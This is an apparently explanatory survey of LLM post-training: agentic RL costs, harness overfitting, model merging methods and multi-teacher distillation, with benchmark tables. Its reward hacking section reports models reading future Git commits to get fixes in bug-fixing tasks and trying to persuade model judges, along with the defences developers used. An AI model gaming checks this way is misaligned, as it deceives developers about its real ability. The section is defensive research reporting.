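Surge AI built the training data and four of the twelve main benchmarks. The average gain was 11.5 points on those four and 7.0 on the other eight. The gap may exist only because Surge AI's benchmarks are closer to the training tasks, but the 7.0-point gain is still the safer estimate of what other users could expect.

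### The cost of long attempts

The Microsoft AI data that Lambert cites also covers other types of problem:

| Type of problem | Median time | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Questions about images | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
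| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

If 16 attempts at a software task each take the median time, they use almost 25 hours of running time in total. They can run in parallel, but they can't be compared until the slowest one finishes. Even a modest project needs considerable hardware. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), for example, used 64 NVIDIA H200 chips and allowed up to 262,144 tokens per trajectory.

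Attempts can also grow longer as training proceeds. *SWE-MILE* (2026) observed this under four reward schemes, partly because its sampling method gave difficult tasks more retries. Attempts grew most when only the final outcome earned a reward, and more slowly when the model also received credit for intermediate milestones. *SPROUT* saves time by restoring the environment and text from the middle of a previous attempt and letting the model try a different continuation, so the model doesn't have to repeat the opening turns.

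### Overfitting to one harness

A model trained in one harness may learn that harness's tool names and formats along with the general skill. NVIDIA's comparison of six harnesses showed that this effect can be large. *ZGCM-1* found that performance dropped substantially when tool descriptions in the data did not match those in the harness.

Mehta and Chen trained their coding model in two harnesses. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it gained 6.3 points in one of them but only 1.6 in a third, unfamiliar harness. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the results at most suggest that the gain is smaller in an unfamiliar harness. Their office-work model gained more than 12 points on each of two benchmarks that used unfamiliar harnesses, which shows that a skill can transfer well when it consists mainly of knowing what to look for.

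The usual remedy is to train in several harnesses. NVIDIA recorded bug-fixing trajectories from two teachers in four harnesses, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* also describes using a diverse collection of harnesses for reinforcement learning. Raoof and colleagues dealt with the problem during testing instead. They ran each 32-billion-weight model both in their own harness and in the one its developers had used, and reported the higher score. This is fair to rival models, but it hides how much each model depends on a familiar harness.

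Some developers want a model to fit one harness closely. Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* describes a coding model that the company post-trained inside GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant. The company reports that programmers accepted the model's code about 10% more often than code from two competing models of similar size. Microsoft then used the model as the starting point for one specialised in Excel. Overfitting to a product's harness may do little harm if the company controls the product in which its model will run.

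### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. Bug-fixing environments are especially vulnerable because their tasks come from real projects, where somebody has already written the solution. Programmers use Git to store every saved version, or commit, of a project. An environment may show the code as it was before the fix but still store the later commits, and a model with command-line access can read the solution in them.

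Xiaomi found this flaw in the official containers for SWE-bench. During reinforcement learning, a model could discover that it could pass tests by looking at future commits, and training would reinforce the habit. The flaw could also inflate benchmark scores. Xiaomi tracked the behaviour in a run with Qwen3-32B by counting suspicious commands, such as one that lists every commit. This measure is rough because programmers also look at a project's history for legitimate reasons. Xiaomi switched to corrected containers for testing and applied the same fix to its own training containers. It says that repeated checks found no such behaviour in its model.

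According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA tried to prevent the model from getting the answer in two ways. It rewrote each project's history so that later commits no longer existed, because a model that knew Git well enough could recover hidden commits. It then blocked commands that could download the history again through Git or from GitHub's websites. NVIDIA's SFT filter had already excluded trajectories with several such commands, so the model had fewer chances to learn them from a teacher.

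Rewards from a model judge need different protection, because the model being trained can try to persuade the judge. Mehta and Chen show their judges only the final answer or the final state of the software, not the model's reasoning. For requests with many constraints, they also instruct the judge not to accept a response's claim that it met a criterion as evidence. On chart questions, an answer that offers two alternative values scores zero.

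## Merging models by arithmetic on their weights

Model merging combines several models into one by arithmetic on their weights, with no further training. A company that trains separate models for coding, mathematics and safety usually wants to release just one. The merged model is the same size as each of the originals and runs just as fast. Keeping all the models and sending each request to the right one would require memory for every model, while running them all and combining their answers would multiply the computation.

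Merging requires models with the same architecture, so that every weight in one has a counterpart in the others. In practice the models must also descend from the same starting model, because networks trained from different random weights may do similar things with their internal units in a different order. For example, if one network has a unit that responds to dates followed by one that responds to names, and another network has them the other way round, averaging the two would give two units that each respond weakly to both. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) cites several methods for matching up the units first, but models that share a starting model don't need them.

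### Why averaging can work

One can picture the loss as a landscape with a dimension for every weight, where low ground means good predictions. If two models lie in the same bowl-shaped valley, their average can't be worse than they are on average:

loss((θ_A + θ_B) / 2) ≤ (loss(θ_A) + loss(θ_B)) / 2

Averaging the weights of two models can produce a model that is better than either. For example, suppose a model has a single weight w and a loss of (w − 1)². Models with weights of 0.8 and 1.2 each have a loss of 0.04, while their average, 1.0, has a loss of zero.

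The argument fails when a region of higher loss separates the models. If the loss is (w² − 1)², models at w = −1 and w = 1 both have zero loss, but their average, w = 0, has a loss of 1.

No real network has a loss this simple. However, the earlier research that Hitit and colleagues review found that models which share part of their training path can usually be averaged with little harm, apparently because a region of low loss connects them. Tuned copies of one model are often connected in this way, since tuning changes the weights only slightly. The argument is weaker for specialists than for checkpoints of a single run, because each specialist has a low loss on its own tasks but may have a high loss on the others' tasks.

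A merge can also leave the low-loss region by moving too far from the starting model. Hitit and colleagues found that the distance between merged models and their starting models was generally below 50 for methods that preserved performance, but often between 100 and 300, and sometimes more, for two methods that damaged it. This is only a correlation, but it is what we would expect if the low-loss region is shaped like a valley.

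### Averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE

Let θ₀ be the weights of the shared starting model and θ₁ to θₙ those of the tuned models. Plain averaging is

θ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ) / n

Developers commonly tune a model several times with different settings, keep the version with the best validation score and discard the rest. *Model soups* (2022) found that averaging the weights of all the versions often gave a better model than keeping only the best. In a weighted average, each model has its own coefficient, and the coefficients add up to 1.

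Task arithmetic works with changes to the weights instead of the weights themselves. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) defines a task vector as the weights of a tuned model minus those of the model it started from. Merging adds the task vectors to the starting model:

τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀

θ = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

The scale λ sets how far the merged model moves. The result is the plain average if λ is 1/n, while every change keeps its full size if λ is 1.

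Subtracting a task vector can also be useful. If a developer tunes a model on toxic text and subtracts the resulting task vector from the original model's weights, the original becomes less likely to produce such text. Analogies combine addition and subtraction. A developer with little French legal data could approximate a task vector for French legal questions by taking the one for English legal questions, adding one for general French text and subtracting one for general English text.

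Two task vectors can push the same weight in opposite directions. *TIES-Merging* (2023) tries to reduce this interference in three steps:

1. Trim each task vector by setting its smallest changes to zero, on the assumption that they are mostly noise.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes across models. The sign of the total becomes the chosen direction.
3. Average only the changes that have the chosen sign, and ignore the others.

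For a single weight, *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) writes the last step as

θ = θ₀ + λ × (sum of the agreeing changes) / (number of agreeing models)

DARE, from *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023), thins out a task vector at random before merging. It drops each change δ with probability p and enlarges the rest to compensate:

new δ = 0 with probability p, and δ / (1 − p) otherwise

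The expected change is (1 − p) × δ / (1 − p) = δ, the same as before. With p at 0.9, each surviving change becomes ten times as large. Each unit in a large network adds up thousands of inputs, so most of the random errors cancel out. Even with 90% of the changes dropped, the model's internal representations of tokens had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the originals, where 1 means the same direction. Dropping changes without enlarging the rest usually gave worse results, and the gap widened as p rose.

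Thinning helps with merging because it leaves fewer weights changed by more than one model. If two models each keep a tenth of their changes, both changes survive in only 1% of the weights that both had changed. DARE only prepares task vectors for merging, so developers can then combine them with task arithmetic or TIES.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has three weights, and two developers each tune a copy of it, called A and B. The lower rows of the table show three ways to merge the copies.

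| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Model A | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Model B | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Task vector of A | +0.4 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Task vector of B | 0 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Plain average | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| TIES, no trimming, λ = 1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

Only A changed the first weight and only B changed the second. Averaging halves both changes because the other model left that weight unchanged. With six specialists, a change made by only one would shrink to a sixth of its size. Task arithmetic keeps these changes at full size, but it would overshoot if both models had learned the same thing. Two changes of +0.4 to one weight would add up to +0.8, whereas TIES would average them to +0.4.

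The two models change the third weight in opposite directions. The changes add up to −0.2 + 0.4 = +0.2, so TIES chooses the positive direction, discards A's change and applies B's in full. The merged model loses whatever A's change contributed. If trimming had kept only the largest of A's three changes, it would have removed the −0.2 before TIES chose a direction.

Versions of TIES differ. Hitit and colleagues' formula divides by the total number of models, including those that disagree. Here it would give (1.2, 1.8, 0.7), with changes half as large.

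### Three uses of the same arithmetic

Developers merge models for different reasons, and success at one use says little about the others.

One use is to average checkpoints from a single training run. Each training step uses a small random batch of data, so the weights jitter around a good position. Averaging several checkpoints cancels some of the jitter, as with the models at 0.8 and 1.2 above. Developers also average runs that differ only in their random seed, which determines, for example, the order of the data. In Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a report on a model for business customers, the coding team averaged the models from its best two or three seeds and got a better starting point for further training. The multilingual team saw a slight gain from averaging after SFT and none after preference learning.

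Merging specialist models is more ambitious, because it aims to keep every skill they learned from different data in one set of weights. Any difference between the models' weights may be necessary for one of those skills, so it can't be treated as noise.

The remaining use is to blend a tuned model back towards an earlier one, to recover something that tuning damaged:

θ = θ_early + t(θ_tuned − θ_early), with t between 0 and 1

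With t at 0.5, model A in the example becomes (1.2, 2.0, 0.4). Cohere's specialists started from a model that could handle long documents, but they lost some of that ability when they trained mostly on short texts. Cohere blended specialists with the earlier model, which recovered much of the lost ability while keeping the new skill. It also blended its coding specialist with that specialist's parent checkpoint after reinforcement learning.

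### Command A

Command A has 111 billion weights and supports 23 languages. Cohere made merging central to its post-training:

1. Train one general model to follow instructions.
2. Train six copies of it with SFT, as specialists in code, safety, mathematics, multilingual work, long documents and retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from documents that a search has found.
3. Merge the six into one model.
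4. Train six copies of the merged model with methods suited to each domain, for example unit tests for code and preference pairs for safety.
5. Merge these six as well.
6. Polish the result with SFT on its best-scoring answers, followed by alternating rounds of preference learning and reinforcement learning.

Both merges were weighted averages. Cohere set the coefficients by hand, raising a specialist's share when its domain lagged and trying small variations around the best candidate. Raising one share lowers the others, and the effect on the other domains was hard to predict. More complicated methods, including task vectors, did not significantly improve the results. Large changes to the coefficients moved a domain's score by only 2 to 3%, which suggests that all the specialists lay in one broad region of low loss.

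Much of the work went into making the specialists compatible. Cohere built merges that left out one specialist at a time to find which ones were hurting the others. Small differences in style or formatting between the specialists' data could cause such conflicts. To address this, Cohere gave every specialist some data from the other domains. The best mathematics models sometimes produced worse merges than slightly weaker ones, and Cohere concluded that consistency between specialists matters more than any one specialist's peak performance.

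The merge itself takes little computation, but testing does not. Cohere tracked about 500 measures, so evaluating candidates became the bottleneck.

On average, the merged model scored 1.8% below the specialists. Most measures stayed within 2.5% of the best specialist's score, and some improved. Merging preserved general ability and retrieval-augmented generation best, and code worst. A few SFT steps at a tenth to a twentieth of the usual learning rate then brought many measures up to or above the specialist's level. According to Cohere, a merge combines the skills but leaves them slightly misaligned inside the network, so a little training can bring them out.

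Human evaluation revealed a larger weakness that didn't show up in the benchmarks. Before polishing, a merged checkpoint won 43.2% of general comparisons with GPT-4o and 30.0% of coding ones, counting each tie as half a win. After polishing, the figures were 50.4% and 46.8%. Merging may not have caused the poor early results, since polishing also taught the model a style that people like. But the results show that keeping the specialists' benchmark scores was not enough to make a good product.

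The released model was worse than its coding specialist at translating COBOL, an old business language, into Python (55.7% against 64.6%), but better on SWE-bench Verified (26.8% against 23.4%). Both merging and polishing took place between the two models, so these scores don't show the effect of merging alone.

Cohere's argument for merging is largely organisational. Separate teams could work in parallel, each with its own data and training method, and rebalance the model afterwards without retraining it. The 1.8% loss is measured against the specialists, so we can't tell from it whether one model trained on all six domains together would have been better or worse.

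### A closed-form merge of two Olmo 3 specialists

The formulas above use only the weights, not the inputs that the weights multiply. A weight has no effect when its input is zero, so two specialists can have different values for it without harm if only one of them ever uses that input. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) take the inputs into account in *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*. They merged two specialists made from the open model Olmo 3 7B. The model's developers had trained one copy on mathematics and another on code, using only reinforcement learning.

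Most of a language model's weights sit in linear layers, which multiply a list of inputs x by a table of weights W. For each layer, Yang and colleagues look for the W that best reproduces each specialist's output on the inputs that specialist receives:

minimise the sum over specialists of the average of ‖Wx − Wᵢx‖²

This is a least-squares problem, so an exact solution exists and nobody has to approach it in small steps:

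W = W₀ + (Δ₁G₁ + Δ₂G₂)(G₁ + G₂)⁻¹

Δᵢ is the specialist's change to the layer. Gᵢ, the average of xxᵀ, records how strong each input is and which inputs tend to be strong together. The formula comes from RegMean, an earlier merging method.

For a single weight, the solution is an average of the models' changes, each weighted by the mean square of the input in that model. In the worked example, A changed the third weight by −0.2 and B changed it by +0.4. If the mean square of that weight's input is 1 in A and 9 in B, the merged change is (−0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 9) / 10 = 0.34, and the weight becomes 0.84. The merged change is closer to B's because the input has a larger mean square in B. If the mean squares were equal, the weight would be the plain average, 0.6.

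To measure the inputs, Yang and colleagues had each specialist answer 256 training problems from its own field. They kept 175 mathematics answers that were correct and complete, and 92 programs that passed all their tests. They then ran each specialist once on its own kept answers and recorded the inputs to every layer. The whole procedure took about 10 GPU-hours. The table gives accuracy in percent.

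| Benchmark | Original model | Mathematics specialist | Code specialist | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 63.4 | 91.8 | 85.6 | 90.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 33.4 | 68.7 | 62.5 | 69.4 |
| AIME24 | 15.8 | 50.0 | 26.7 | 50.0 |
| AIME25 | 10.0 | 43.3 | 30.0 | 38.3 |
| HMMT25 | 8.3 | 30.8 | 15.0 | 27.5 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 45.7 | 71.3 | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| MBPP+ (code) | 44.2 | 62.4 | 69.3 | 67.5 |
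| Average | 31.6 | 59.8 | 53.6 | 61.1 |

The merged model has the highest average, but mainly because each specialist is weak in the other's field. Using the right specialist for each test is a stricter comparison and would average 62.8. The merged model scores 1.8 points below that and keeps about 94% of the specialists' gains over the original model, which is a very good result for 10 GPU-hours.

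Part of the gap on AIME25 comes from number formats. Yang and colleagues tested the specialists in the 16-bit release format and the merged model in another 16-bit format with finer steps. In the finer format, the mathematics specialist scored 39.2%, within one percentage point of the merged model. Reinforcement learning had changed each weight by only about one step of the release format, so rounding to that format noticeably distorts a merged update.

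The need for the added complexity is less clear. Simple task arithmetic with λ at 1 scored 92.0% on MATH-500, 81.7% on HumanEval+ and 69.3% on MBPP+, about as good as the more complex method. Yang and colleagues base their case on AIME25, where task arithmetic scored 34.2%, as did their own method when they used all the specialists' answers. Removing answers that had fallen into endless repetition raised the score to 40.0%, so the merge had partly been reproducing the specialist's repetition. Only 19 of the 256 mathematics answers had this fault, but each ran to the limit of 31,744 tokens, so they made up about 23% of the text.

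That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. AIME25 has 30 problems, and the models attempted each one four times, so a gain of 5.8 points is seven more correct answers out of 120. The version that kept only correct and complete answers also scored 40.0%, and the 95% interval for its gain runs from −1.7 to +13.3 points. The experiment gives stronger evidence that merging can combine two specialists of this kind than that any particular formula is best.

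### What happens with a random mixture of models

Hitit and colleagues tested whether merging whatever tuned versions of a model are publicly available produces a better general model. They took two Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion weights, all released assistants that had already been through post-training, and collected 12 tuned versions of each from the internet. These included models for Italian, finance, home automation and judging offers on a television show for investors, and several that their makers had modified not to refuse requests. The researchers merged random subsets and averaged the results over 16 benchmarks.

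The starting models averaged 55.3%. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Method | 2 models merged | 6 models | 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.74 | +1.02 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −0.37 | +1.07 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.04 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.97 | −5.36 |

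Model Stock pulls the average back towards the starting model when the tuned versions' weights have changed in different directions. Subspace Boosting, TSV-Merge and Iso-C split the weight changes into separate directions and adjust their strength or overlap.

Task arithmetic, the oldest of the six methods, was the only one to give a dependable gain on its own. Every merge of six or more models beat its starting model, even though three quarters of the individual tuned versions were worse than the model they came from. The gain was small, at about one point, and the more elaborate methods added little or did harm.

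The weak results for TIES depend partly on its settings. After a search, Hitit and colleagues kept only the largest 10% of changes and set λ to 0.1, compared with 1 for task arithmetic, so TIES could hardly move the model in either direction.

They also report that task arithmetic beat the best individual version for three of the four starting models. That comparison is hard to trust because, according to their figures, 75% of the individual versions of Qwen3 4B scored above the version listed as the best, which is impossible.

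This study's findings are compatible with the Olmo 3 merge. Yang and colleagues wanted to keep two known skills that came from similar training, whereas Hitit and colleagues hoped that combining many unrelated changes would improve the model generally. When Hitit and colleagues merged only mathematics and medical models, the result did nearly as well in each field as a merge of that field's models alone. So merging seems fairly reliable for preserving distinct skills, but much less reliable for creating a generally better model.

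### When specialists have moved too far apart

Merging can lose even distinct skills if the specialists are far from their starting point. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, tested this at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. They trained six specialists from one checkpoint of a 35-billion-weight model, each with large-scale SFT followed by reinforcement learning. On average, the specialists scored 3.57 points above the checkpoint. The table shows how much of that gain each merge recovered.

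| Method | Average score | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Shared checkpoint | 70.10 | 0% |
| Plain averaging | 70.96 | 24.1% |
| Task arithmetic | 71.42 | 37.1% |
| TIES | 71.61 | 42.3% |
| Specialists, each in its own field | 73.67 | 100% |

All three merges scored below the specialists' starting checkpoint on general reasoning and on business tasks with tools. Plain averaging included that checkpoint along with the specialists, so a change that only one specialist had made shrank to a seventh of its size.

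The contrast with Olmo 3 is consistent with the idea of a shared valley. Reinforcement learning alone had barely moved the Olmo 3 weights, while large-scale SFT can move a model's weights a long way. But the two experiments also differ in the number of specialists, the tasks and the size of the gains, so how far the weights moved is only the most likely explanation.

Better coefficients may not solve the problem. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *P2-MOPD*, point out that a task-arithmetic merge of four specialists can move in only four directions, one per task vector. It can trade one domain against another, but it can't make an adjustment that none of the specialists contains. With equal coefficients, their merge of models for medicine, law, finance and instruction following recovered less than half of the gains. Training only the coefficients still fell far short of training the weights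 as well. Liang and colleagues therefore start distillation from a merge. Wang and colleagues do the same, and keep adjusting the coefficients while distillation runs.

### Is merging post-training?

Merging changes a model's behaviour after pre-training, but plain averaging of weights uses no examples, loss function or gradient steps. Whether it counts as post-training therefore depends on how strictly one reads the word "training".

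The case against counting merging as post-training is that training means adjusting a model in response to data, and averaging the weights of already trained models doesn't do that. Merging also isn't tied to any stage, since developers can average checkpoints within a pre-training run. Quantization changes the weights after training too, yet few people would call it post-training.

The comparison with quantization is the weakest part of this case. Quantization is meant to preserve a model's abilities, while merging specialists is meant to add to them, as SFT and reinforcement learning are, by giving one model a combination of abilities that no single specialist had. Practitioners also treat merging as part of post-training. Cohere includes its two merges among the phases of post-training, and *Generalizing Agentic Robotics via Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (Liu, Dao and colleagues,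 2026) lists weight merging as one of four common ways to combine specialists in post-training.

Requiring a gradient step for a method to count as training also leads to odd results. Yang and colleagues fit their merged layers to data by solving an equation. If they had reached the same solution through many small gradient steps, people would readily call it training, although the weights would be nearly identical. Cohere's staff chose their coefficients using benchmark scores, which also fits the model to data, though it adjusts only a few numbers.

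Merging tuned models is best classed as post-training, even when it involves no training. It meets the three conditions of the working definition because it changes the weights, comes after pre-training and aims to make the model more useful. Averaging checkpoints within a pre-training run doesn't meet the timing condition, so it belongs to pre-training. The closed-form merge is closer to training than the term "training-free" implies, because its weights depend on text the specialist models generated.

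## Combining specialists by distillation

A developer could avoid merging by training one model on every domain at once, but gains in one domain often come with losses in another, which Xiaomi calls the "see-saw" effect. All domains share the same weights, so an update that improves bug fixing can make the model worse at mathematics. With a broad mixture, each batch also contains few examples of each kind. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, this is why NVIDIA trained specialists after a stage of reinforcement learning on many kinds of task.

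Training on one domain after another has a similar problem. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 30 billion weights on instruction following, then mathematics, then software engineering. The final model had 98% of a specialist's gain in instruction following but only 57% in mathematics, where its scores fell during the software-engineering stage.

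Multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) trains the specialists separately, then trains one student to match their token probabilities. Unlike merging, it does not combine the specialists' weights.

### How the method works

Ma and colleagues describe the procedure that Xiaomi used for MiMo-V2-Flash:

1. Train one model with SFT on data from all the domains.
2. Make a copy for each domain and train it with the method that suits that domain, usually reinforcement learning. These specialists become the teachers, and their weights no longer change.
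3. Use the SFT model from step 1 as the student. Give it a prompt and let it write a complete answer.
4. Pass the answer to the teacher for that prompt's domain. The teacher computes the probability it would have given each token in the answer, but writes nothing itself.
5. Update the student, then repeat from step 3 with new prompts.

Scoring an existing answer is much faster than generating one. Ma and colleagues ran the teachers while the student was generating its answers and found that the teachers added almost no time.

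The loss compares the student with the teacher at every position in the student's answer:

loss = average over positions of KL(student's probabilities ‖ teacher's probabilities)

This is called the reverse KL divergence because ordinary distillation puts the teacher first. Putting the student first weights each token by the student's own probability. This penalizes the student heavily for writing text to which the teacher assigns low probability, but only lightly for neglecting one of several good answers the teacher might have given.

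Most developers estimate this loss from the one token that the student actually wrote at each position. The training signal for that token is

signal = log[teacher's probability / student's probability]

Suppose the student wrote a token that it had given a probability of 0.2, and the teacher gives it 0.6. The signal is log(0.6/0.2) = +1.10, so training makes the token more likely. If the student had given the token 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the signal is log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61, and training makes the token less likely. When both models give the token the same probability, the signal is zero. Ma and colleagues limit the signal to between −5 and +5 so that a single extreme disagreement can't dominate an update.

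The signal replaces the advantage in GRPO, but it varies from token to token, so a teacher can give a sound first step a high score and the mistake that follows it a low one. The student can also learn from it when every attempt at a problem fails. By default, Xiaomi adds the GRPO advantage, multiplied by a coefficient, to this signal, so its student can also learn from whether the answer was right. For agent tasks, developers leave tool results out of the loss, as in other tool-use training.

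Training can be unbalanced across domains even when each prompt goes to the right teacher. *Open-MOPD* (2026) points out that averaging the loss over tokens gives domains with long answers a larger share of the training. In the six-specialist experiment at Kuaishou, for example, Liang and colleagues report average answers of 1,100 tokens for perception and 5,500 for general reasoning. With equal numbers of prompts, general reasoning would have five times the weight of perception.

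### MiMo-V2-Flash's gains and losses

For each benchmark, Xiaomi compared the best teacher with MiMo-V2-Flash before and after distillation. When no specialist was better than the student's earlier version, that version served as the teacher.

| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 (reinforcement learning) | 94.1 |
| HMMT February 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 (reinforcement learning) | 84.4 |
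| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 (reinforcement learning) | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | 67.8 | 74.2 (reinforcement learning) | 73.4 |
| Tau2-Bench (customer service) | 75.9 | 79.6 (reinforcement learning) | 80.3 |
| Tau2-Bench Telecom | 92.7 | 95.0 (reinforcement learning) | 95.3 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 (SFT) | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 84.7 | 84.7 (itself) | 84.9 |
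| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 84.9 | 84.9 (itself) | 84.3 |
| HLE, no tools (expert questions) | 21.2 | 21.2 (itself) | 22.1 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 (itself) | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (itself) | 86.2 |

The student beat its teacher on five of the six benchmarks where the teacher was trained with reinforcement learning, and came within a point on the sixth. On BrowseComp, it closed only 2.9 points of the 9.2-point gap with its teacher. Its creative writing score fell by 3.9 points, even though the teacher was the student's own earlier version and the aim was to change nothing. These last two results contradict Xiaomi's claim that the method preserves the best teacher's performance in all domains.

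Ma and colleagues' later account of the same model omits both results because it covers only teachers trained with reinforcement learning. It adds a test of instruction following, IFBench, on which the student's score rose from 55.4 to 66.7, compared with 68.9 for a teacher.

### A comparison with the alternatives

MiMo-V2-Flash's table can't show whether another method would have done as well. Ma and colleagues tested this by running each method on the 30-billion-weight model from the same SFT checkpoint. The mathematics column averages scores from two contests, and the instruction column averages scores from two benchmarks. The last column gives the average share of the specialists' gains that each method achieved.

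| Method | Mathematics | Instruction following | SWE-bench Verified | Share of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 50.0 | 63.4 | 35.8 | 0% |
| Separate specialists | 59.2 | 87.0 | 51.2 | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning, all domains mixed | 58.2 | 84.8 | 48.8 | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning, one domain after another | 55.2 | 86.5 | 47.8 | 78% |
| SFT on the specialists' answers | 57.5 | 87.2 | 45.8 | 82% |
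| Plain weight averaging | 53.7 | 71.3 | 39.6 | 33% |
| Task arithmetic | 56.7 | 87.0 | 48.8 | 86% |
| MOPD | 58.4 | 85.9 | 50.4 | 94% |

MOPD came closest to the specialists overall, but its lead over mixed reinforcement learning is small. On SWE-bench Verified, where each model attempted each of the 500 tasks once, the lead is eight tasks. MOPD also reached its final level in instruction following and software engineering after 25,000 to 30,000 samples per domain, compared with 150,000 to 180,000 for mixed reinforcement learning. However, that count excludes the 150,000 to 175,000 samples used to train each specialist, so the whole process doesn't necessarily use less compute.

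The practical advantages may matter more to a large company. As with Cohere's merges, teams can work independently, and if one specialist's training fails, developers have to retrain only that specialist. They can also repeat the cycle by training new specialists from the distilled student. When Ma and colleagues did so for mathematics and instruction following, the overall share of gains rose from 94% to 99%. NVIDIA also used two rounds for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

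### When teacher and student are too different

A teacher's probabilities are most useful on text that resembles its own. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger and stronger model with a different training history. The specialist had raised the student's score on the 2026 AIME contest from 54.5% to 65.3%, but with the larger model as teacher the score fell to 51.6%. At the start of training, the student diverged about five times as much from the larger model as it had from the specialist.

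NVIDIA had this problem with its own specialists. Different teams had developed them in parallel with the student, often with separate SFT data, so they had learned different ways of working. NVIDIA therefore warmed up the student before distillation with a light round of SFT on the kind of data the specialists had learned from. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* compares the results on three benchmarks, including GDPVal, which tests professional office work.

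| Benchmark | Student before | MOPD without warm-up | MOPD with warm-up | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPVal | 28.9 | 35.3 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| BrowseComp | 31.0 | 33.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| HLE, no tools | 25.6 | 26.3 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

According to NVIDIA, the warm-up makes the student write trajectories more like the teacher's, which makes the teacher's scores more reliable. That explanation fits the large gains on the two agent benchmarks. But the warm-up also trains the skill itself, and the comparison doesn't include a student that had the warm-up without distillation. Some of the 11.4-point difference on GDPVal may therefore come directly from SFT.

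The warm-up hardly helped on HLE, a set of very difficult questions from many fields. NVIDIA attributes this to what the reasoning teacher had learned from large-scale SFT on answers by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If the student rarely attempts the right line of reasoning, the teacher can rarely reward it. On-policy distillation is therefore better at teaching a student to choose well among things it already does than at teaching it new ones.

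### Starting from a merge

Merging can also bring the student closer to its teachers before distillation. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, combine the two steps in a method called Uni-MOPD. They used five specialists made from one vision-language model, one each for scientific reasoning, general image questions, documents, computer screens and spatial tasks. They merged the specialists with equal weights to make the student, then distilled the same specialists into it. The table gives average scores over 19 benchmarks for several students.

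| Student | Before distillation | After 50 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.1 | 66.5 |
| SFT on pooled data from all domains | 65.9 | 69.0 |
| Document specialist, the best single model | 68.4 | 69.7 |
| Merge with hand-tuned coefficients | 68.5 | 69.8 |
| Merge with equal coefficients | 67.6 | 69.8 |

Using the best specialist in each domain would give a score of 70.9. The equal merge closed about three quarters of the gap between the starting model and that score without any training, and 50 distillation updates raised this to 92%. Distillation from the original model needed 200 updates to reach 67.7, roughly the merged model's score before distillation. The benefit of searching for better merge coefficients disappeared during distillation.

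On individual benchmarks, distillation generally helped most where the specialist was furthest ahead of the merged model. On We-Math, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, the specialist led by 12.6 points, and distillation raised the merged model's score by 7.6. On spatial tasks, the final model scored 57.1, higher than its teacher's 56.0, partly because the merge had kept useful skills from the other specialists.

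The comparison with pooled SFT is less informative than it looks because the specialists, unlike the pooled model, had been trained with reinforcement learning, and two of them had started from SFT on several domains. The comparison among starting points is stronger because every student received the same distillation, but it covers only one family of models, mostly with one training run per setting.

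### Does the student have to write its own answers?

An alternative that takes less compute is to collect good answers from the specialists once and use them for SFT. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons were unfair to this method, because SFT works best at a higher learning rate than on-policy distillation and benefits more from discarding the teacher's failed attempts. In the paper's experiments, changing the learning rate alone moved SFT's validation score by up to 11.3 points.

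They tuned each method separately on four models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. One set of specialists covered mathematics, instruction following and database queries, and the other covered three agent tasks. The figures below are for the largest model.

| Specialists | Method | Gains recovered | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed skills | SFT | 98.2% | 26 |
| Mixed skills | MOPD | 97.9% | 383 |
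| Three agent tasks | SFT | 99.0% | 18 |
| Three agent tasks | MOPD | 99.3% | 416 |

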